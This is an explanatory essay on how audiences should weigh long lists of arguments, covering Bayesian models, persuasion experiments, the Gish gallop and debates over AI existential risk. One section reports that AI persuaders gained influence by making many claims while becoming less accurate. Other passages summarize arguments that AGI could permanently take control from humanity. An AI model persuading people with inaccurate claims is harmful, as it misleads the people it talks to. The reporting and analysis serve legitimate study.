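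A listener can reasonably draw the same conclusion even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine villagers who search a forest for dozens of animals known from legends. A museum displays every photograph that seems to show one. If the museum has many blurry photographs of one animal and no clear ones, the villagers must have looked hard for that animal, and they would probably have taken a clear photograph by now if it existed. If another animal has no photographs, the villagers may not have looked for it. The animal with many blurry photographs can therefore be less likely to exist than the animal with none.

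Their mathematical model assumes honest studies and a single bias, which is that only successful studies get published. Weak studies succeed with probability γ_w if the claim is true and α_w if it is false. For strong studies, the probabilities are γ_s and α_s. The number of studies depends on how interested people are in the claim, which the reader does not know. Let c be the average number of weak studies for each strong one, and let r be the mean of the reader's distribution for the level of interest, divided by its variance. When that distribution is a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, each additional published weak study multiplies the odds by

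$$\frac{\gamma_w}{\alpha_w}\times\frac{r+c\,\alpha_w+\alpha_s}{r+c\,\gamma_w+\gamma_s}$$

The first fraction is the study's ordinary likelihood ratio. The second is less than 1 because another weak study suggests greater interest, and greater interest makes the lack of strong studies more suspicious.

Suppose weak studies succeed 20% of the time if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, while strong ones succeed 90% and 1% of the time. Taken alone, a weak success has a likelihood ratio of 4. If people run equal numbers of weak and strong studies on average, and the variance in interest equals its mean, each weak success in the model doubles the odds. If the variance is ten times the mean, each one nearly halves them. The change from helping to hurting comes when the variance is about 3.5 times the mean. (Chikina and Pegden give 3.7, because they entered 0.4 in one place where the weak studies'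 success rate of 0.2 should go.)

These results depend on better evidence being easy to get. A historian who offers six weak arguments about a medieval king's motives gives no cause for suspicion, since nobody expects a decisive document to have survived. Sinick was mostly interested in questions like this, where strong arguments are rare whichever side is right. The results also depend on the speaker being someone who would know about the stronger evidence. Faint praise from a stranger is weaker evidence against a job applicant than faint praise from the applicant's former boss.

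Listeners may also wonder why a speaker gave reasons at all. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues suggest that people normally give reasons when they expect disagreement, so offering several for an apparently harmless decision may make listeners wonder what is wrong with it. In their experiment, unnecessary reasons led people to infer that the speaker had expected disagreement. The reasons also seemed less effective as a result, but the researchers think they need more experiments to be sure.

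### How audiences respond to longer lists

Most people expect more arguments to be more persuasive. When the marketing researcher Rhia Catapano asked 249 people whether a high or low number of arguments would work better, 59% chose the high number. In classic work, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three (reported in Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985, *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*).

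Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes a study in which undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a campus policy. The editorial gave either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. Students with little personal stake in the policy found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether strong or weak. Students with a larger stake read more carefully, and nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but nine weak ones persuaded them less. If this holds, a long list of weak arguments would work mainly on people who aren't paying much attention. According to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, researchers have hardly ever replicated this study. A project there began four replications in June 2026 and will run until 2029.

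In Catapano's own experiments, with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, a long list helped less. In the first, 369 people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the author was more expert but also more biased. They rated the coffee slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In the second, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, but did not make the restaurant more attractive.

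A third experiment, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews from one to ten. Perceived expertise and bias both rose as soon as there was a second review, partly because 84% of participants expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant. Catapano accepts that the normal number would be higher for an editorial or a meeting. The claim that expertise and bias cancel out comes from a statistical analysis of people's ratings, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one of the two directly.

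A later series, reported in *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), came closer to doing that. According to Rinaldo's summary for presenters, *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, 475 participants read an email that gave either one argument or nine for a ballot measure, and the two versions were about equally persuasive. The longer version did better when the researchers told participants to listen to experts, and the shorter one did better when they warned participants about people with an agenda.

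Weak arguments can also reduce the effect of a strong one. Suppose one argument has a likelihood ratio of 9, which takes a listener from 50% to 90%. An independent argument with a ratio of 1.2 should then take the listener to about 92%. But in the four experiments of *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), on subjects including railway construction and health checks, adding clearly weak arguments made a strong one less persuasive, as if people averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. Weaver, Hock and Garcia, in *“Top 10” reasons*, studied real lists that government agencies and charities had written to encourage people to stop smoking, vote or exercise, and found that the milder reasons made the lists less persuasive.

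Averaging is a mistake if the arguments are independent and nobody selected them, but it makes more sense when they come from a speaker. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (Kokotajlo, 2023) quotes a comment by Ronny Fernandez, who points out that a very bad argument is evidence of poor judgement, which makes it more likely that the speaker's best argument has a hidden flaw. It also suggests that the speaker is willing to use faulty arguments to win. When Kokotajlo listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, people would seize on a dubious one far down the list and, if he could not defend it, reject the rest. One reader offered the simpler explanation that people have more to say about a dubious point than about one they accept.

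### Experiments with AI persuaders

AI systems can produce far more claims in a conversation than people can, so researchers can use them to study quantity on a large scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with AI models about political issues. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

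*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered studies with 18,978 conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the positions they expected to argue best and prepared for about eight hours.

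The AI was more persuasive than the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second. The researchers then limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0.

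Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The fit uses a logarithmic scale, so each extra claim matters less than the one before, and going from 4 claims to 12 has about the same effect as going from 12 to 37.

This does not show that the number of claims caused the persuasion, because slowing the AI also changed the length and speed of its messages. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, which is a reason to think that length alone was not responsible. But something besides the number of claims must have helped the coached debaters, who did as well as the slowed AI. They made only four or five claims per conversation, judging by the increase the researchers report, while the slowed AI made 12.

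The study also can't show why a larger number of claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, as independent weak arguments should. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing, or listeners might treat the number itself as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's less involved students apparently did. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit all of these explanations. An experiment that varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same would at least separate the effect of number from the effect of pace.

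When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI had instructions to defend a fixed position, so like the columnist it would have produced many claims whether or not the position was right. The number of claims was therefore almost no evidence for the position, though their content could have been. But participants had trouble judging whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

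## How can one tell a Gish gallop from a fair list of arguments?

The Gish gallop is named after Duane Gish, who debated evolution in public in the United States. He was a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, which promoted creationism. Trott (1994), in *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish*, wrote that Gish had held well over 300 debates and described his presentation as formulaic and extraordinarily successful.

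The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop" in 1994, when she directed the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994), she complained about debates in which the creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more errors than an opponent could correct. In one of her examples, the creationist needs only one sentence to tell the audience that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary scientist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The opponent then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that scientists don't accept a claim because of who made it. Even if the opponent answers several such points, people go home thinking "Yeah, but" about one that went unanswered.

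Giving both sides more time doesn't solve this. Suppose a claim takes 15 seconds to make and two minutes to refute. In 45 minutes the speaker can make 180 claims and the opponent can refute 22 of them. If each side gets 90 minutes, about seven eighths of the claims still go unanswered.

Scott therefore proposed limiting the topics. The creationist would speak for ten minutes on one topic, the evolutionist would reply for five, and the creationist would finish with two. They would then swap roles for a second topic. On the first topic the creationist would still have 12 minutes to the evolutionist's five, but five minutes may be enough to answer a case on a single topic. According to Scott, the Institute refused to debate whenever anyone offered it this format, and she suspected that it had a lot to lose.

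Scott was a campaigner describing her experience, and she did not measure how audiences changed their minds. She wrote that most people at these debates had come to cheer for the creationist, some of them arriving in church buses, so it is hard to know how much of Gish's success came from the number of his claims.

### What the charge requires

Scott's complaint requires that the arguments are poor, that refuting them takes longer than making them, and that there is too little time to answer them, so a long list alone is not enough. Logically Fallacious' *Gish Gallop* illustrates this with the 2012 presidential debate between Mitt Romney and Barack Obama. Many people accused Romney of a Gish gallop, but if his arguments were strong, he was only guilty of presenting too many at once.

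Scott later used a looser definition. NCSE quotes her as saying in 2023 that the speaker produces a mass of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent can't refute in the time available. A history of the term, *Gish gallop* (2024), mentions a separate name, "squid ink", for a flood of accurate and relevant points. The distinction is useful because both tactics are unfair to the opponent, but only a Gish gallop also misinforms the audience.

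People began to use the term outside debates about evolution in about 2010. That year the physicist Greg Gbur applied it to a page on the website Conservapedia that listed 24 supposed counterexamples to relativity. Nobody had to answer the page within a time limit, but Gbur complained that most readers would be impressed by the amount of "evidence" and would not look closely at it. Readers' patience can run out just as a debater's time can, so the term makes some sense here. Gbur also claimed that every point on the list was misleading, incoherent or dishonest.

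### Five questions to ask about a list

1. *Does each item favour the claim when examined alone?* Logically Fallacious warns that a thousand bad arguments don't add up to a good one. This is true of arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1, but 100 independent arguments with a ratio of just 1.05 would multiply the odds by about 130. Hardly anyone can tell a ratio of 1.05 from a ratio of 1, so a list of 100 very slight arguments could be worth a great deal or nothing, and its readers would have no way to know.
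2. *Could the items have failed separately?* If ten items all assume that radiometric dating is unreliable, they count for little more than one. They are also cheaper to refute, because a single explanation of how the dating works answers all ten.
3. *Did the speaker report contrary items?* This matters less in a debate, where the opponent can supply them, than in an article or a speech that nobody answers.
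4. *Can the opponent answer at leisure?* Scott (2004), in *Confronting Creationism*, recommended written debates on the internet because they have no limit on time or space and let each side cite its sources. Somebody still has to do the work. A writer at NeuroLogica Blog took four posts to answer a creationist's list of 44 reasons to reject evolution, most of which other people had refuted before.
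5. *Does the speaker name the strongest item and withdraw refuted ones?* Naming the strongest item saves the opponent work, because if it fails the others are probably worse. A speaker who never withdraws anything can present the same list to the next audience as if nobody had answered it.

A list of sound arguments is not a Gish gallop, even if its author is stubborn and one-sided. A list of poor arguments is not one either, in Scott's original sense, if the opponent has plenty of time to reply. Overlapping items and missing counterarguments are reasons to give the length of a list less weight, but lists by honest authors often have both problems.

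### Arguments in parallel and in series

*Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses terms from electrical circuits to distinguish two kinds of argument. The steps of a conjunctive argument are in series, and the whole can be no stronger than its weakest step. Separate arguments for the same conclusion are in parallel, and together they should be at least as strong as the best of them. If someone gives five examples of a phenomenon and two are far-fetched, the other three still count, so a critic can't refute the whole theory by refuting one bad example. The post advises inspecting all of another person's parallel arguments before rejecting them.

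One reader called this a recipe for Gish gallops. The reader had seen lists of 100 arguments against evolution, and by this standard would have to answer all 100 before saying that a list's author rejected evolution for poor reasons. Another commenter thought checking two arguments would be enough if both were terrible, because the author had endorsed them and so evidently couldn't tell good arguments from bad.

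The poster accepted this but replied that the bad arguments show only that their author is a poor judge of arguments. Showing that evolution is true takes an argument in favour of evolution. The first reader had only meant to draw a conclusion about the author, but now saw a different problem. If every bad argument counts against its author's judgement, as Fernandez also thought, perhaps no list is ever truly parallel.

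How much mistakes in a list matter depends on how far listeners have to trust its author. They are a good reason to doubt the author's report of an unpublished measurement elsewhere in the list, but not a calculation that listeners have repeated for themselves.

### What a sample of the list can show

A reader who has no time to check 100 arguments can check a few at random. The table gives the chance that every argument checked is bad, depending on how many of the 100 are sound.

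| Sound arguments out of 100 | Two random picks both fail | Ten random picks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 58% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.06% |

Two failures are strong evidence that the author was careless. A careful author whose list was 90% sound would produce two failures less than 1% of the time, while a careless one whose list was 20% sound would do so 64% of the time, which makes them about 70 times as likely from the careless author.

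The same two failures are very weak evidence about whether the list contains a sound argument. Even after ten failures, a reader who had thought it equally likely that the list contained one sound argument or none would be only 53% confident that it contained none. If that one argument were decisive, the conclusion could be true even though the rest of the list was terrible.

A reader who checks only some of the arguments has to choose them fairly. A critic who picks the ten worst items from a long list can show ten failures even if 90% of the list is sound. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested always checking the first few arguments, because this shows that the critic didn't pick the easiest targets and because authors have a reason to put their strongest arguments first.

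Another commenter objected that stopping early hides information. Suppose everyone who knows a subject has heard the same two respectable arguments for a claim, and each person has also thought of two new ones that are probably wrong. If they know a reader will stop after two mistakes, they will offer only the familiar two. The reader then hears those two a thousand times and misses the thousand new ones, ten of which are correct.

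The reply was that a person with limited time does better to look somewhere that isn't known to be full of bad evidence. Stopping early is a defence against people who try to exhaust their opponents, but it needn't apply to somebody who has only two new arguments. That person could first make sure the reader knows the standard arguments and then present the new ones.

This seems right for a single reader, who in the example would have to examine 100 new arguments for each correct one. It is less convincing for a whole field, because 100 readers could split the thousand new arguments and check ten each.

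### Yudkowsky's list of lethalities

In *Most arguments for AI doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner (2024) makes a complaint much like the charge of a Gish gallop, though he doesn't use the term. He sorts the arguments that AI will destroy humanity into two groups. The bad ones are long lists of claims, mostly without evidence, and he ignores them. The weak ones mostly repeat that powerful systems are unpredictable, so he counts them together as one bit of evidence, which means doubling the odds. He says this raises a prediction market's estimate from 13% to 30%, but doubling the odds raises it only to 23%. Reaching 30% would take a likelihood ratio of nearly 3.

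His main example of a bad list is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which gives 43 numbered reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky himself calls it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He explains that people have different reasons for expecting to survive, and that some get loudly upset if he doesn't address theirs first.

Many of the items are therefore not evidence of disaster on their own. One is a reply to people who think humanity could just decide not to build AGI, and another to people who would build only weak systems. A reader who never believed in either escape learns little from these replies. Critics of evolution can lose one of their 100 arguments and still have 99, but if one of these replies is wrong and the escape would work, humanity survives.

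The items would also fail together. Yudkowsky writes that practically all the danger comes from having to get things right on the first critical try, since an AGI that kills everyone leaves no chance to learn from the mistake. Several later items explain why success with weaker systems might not carry over to dangerous ones. If experiments on weaker systems were a good guide, all of those items would lose much of their force. Yudkowsky presents opposing views mainly as errors to correct, although he says the problem is solvable in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

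On the other hand, Yudkowsky says which point matters most, and his opponents could answer in writing. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, did so the same month with numbered lists of agreements and disagreements. Christiano agreed that powerful AI might well take control from humanity permanently, and that the first critical try has to succeed. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments and failures beforehand. Many of Yudkowsky's 43 items depend on the point Christiano disputed, so he could respond to it without refuting them all.

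*AGI Ruin* is therefore not a Gish gallop, but nobody should count it as 43 pieces of evidence. Zoellner ignores long lists because their writers select the arguments, and he could easily write 100 for the opposite view. He would rather consult a survey of experts or a prediction market. He is right to be unimpressed by the list's length, but he should still read the argument that Yudkowsky considers the most important.

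Zoellner also asks for arguments that fit in a sentence or two, because each additional step is another chance to be wrong. A commenter, RobertM, replied that the length of an argument depends largely on what the listener already accepts, and that many details are explanations that could be wrong without undermining the conclusion. Another commenter, TAG, added that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make it more likely to be true. The danger of having only one try can be stated in two sentences, but it takes much longer to settle whether practice on weaker systems would be enough, which is what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

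### A list printed with its counterarguments

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by the research group AI Impacts in August 2024, avoids several of these problems. It breaks each argument into steps, adds counterarguments and, in most cases, names people who have discussed the argument favourably. For example, one argument is that AI will have very large impacts, and that large impacts generally bring large risks. The counterargument is that electricity production also has very large impacts, but the group doesn't consider electricity producers an existential risk. The group warns in a footnote that the ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. It also asked readers to vote on each argument.

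AI Impacts also chose the counterarguments, so a sceptic might have chosen better ones. An AI researcher responded with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, which argues overall that the risk is real but far enough away for work on both AI's capabilities and its safety to continue. A reader who only counted arguments would now find ten on each side and learn nothing from the count. But AI Impacts shows the steps of each argument, so a reader can find the exact step that the researcher disputes.

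### Doctorow's charge against the AI industry

In *Criticizing the everything machine* (2026), the writer and technology activist Cory Doctorow says he thinks of the Gish gallop whenever anyone asks him to comment on AI. A radio producer had invited him to discuss whether there was "a problem with AI governance" in a 13-minute segment. Doctorow asked whether this meant oversight of automated decisions, democratic control over data centres, workers' influence on how AI affects jobs, the right to opt out of AI customer service, or the danger of runaway AI. The producer wanted all of them, which left about two and a half minutes for each. A newspaper editor then asked him to cover the subject in 800 words and also to say whether AI was the next Industrial Revolution.

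Doctorow blames the AI industry for making so many claims that a reasonable critical conversation is almost impossible. But the producer and the editor caused the shortage of time. Most of the five topics are also complaints about AI that its critics raise more often than its sellers do. The industry's companies make different claims for different purposes, and no single speaker could name the strongest claim or withdraw the ones that fail.

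The charge would fit better if Doctorow aimed it at a particular executive who made twenty doubtful claims in a short interview. He can also answer without a time limit, and has done so in his new book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, which Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) describes as a guide to thinking differently about the technology. His complaint is a good reason to refuse a 13-minute segment on five subjects, but it has no bearing on whether any particular claim about AI is true.

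### When the charge replaces an answer

A critic can use the charge to dismiss a good argument along with the bad ones around it. In the same post, Doctorow describes runaway AI as the idea that a "word-guessing program" will wake up, become God and turn everyone into paperclips. In the July This Is Hell! interview *How To Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, he called debates about this absurd and said they distract from real political discussions. They may well do that, but the claim could still be true. His caricature also leaves out the argument Yudkowsky considers most important, that there may be no second chance to correct a mistake.

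Scott did not answer every creationist claim either. She advised scientists who insisted on debating to attack creationist ideas such as flood geology rather than defend evolution. But she also wanted them to tell the audience that they could find the evidence for evolution in libraries, university courses and scientific journals. Anyone who doubted her could look up the answer to a particular point.

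A critic who accuses a speaker of a Gish gallop can support the accusation by saying which arguments they checked, how they chose them and what was wrong with each. If the speaker has named a strongest argument, the critic should check that one too, even if it comes near the end of the list.
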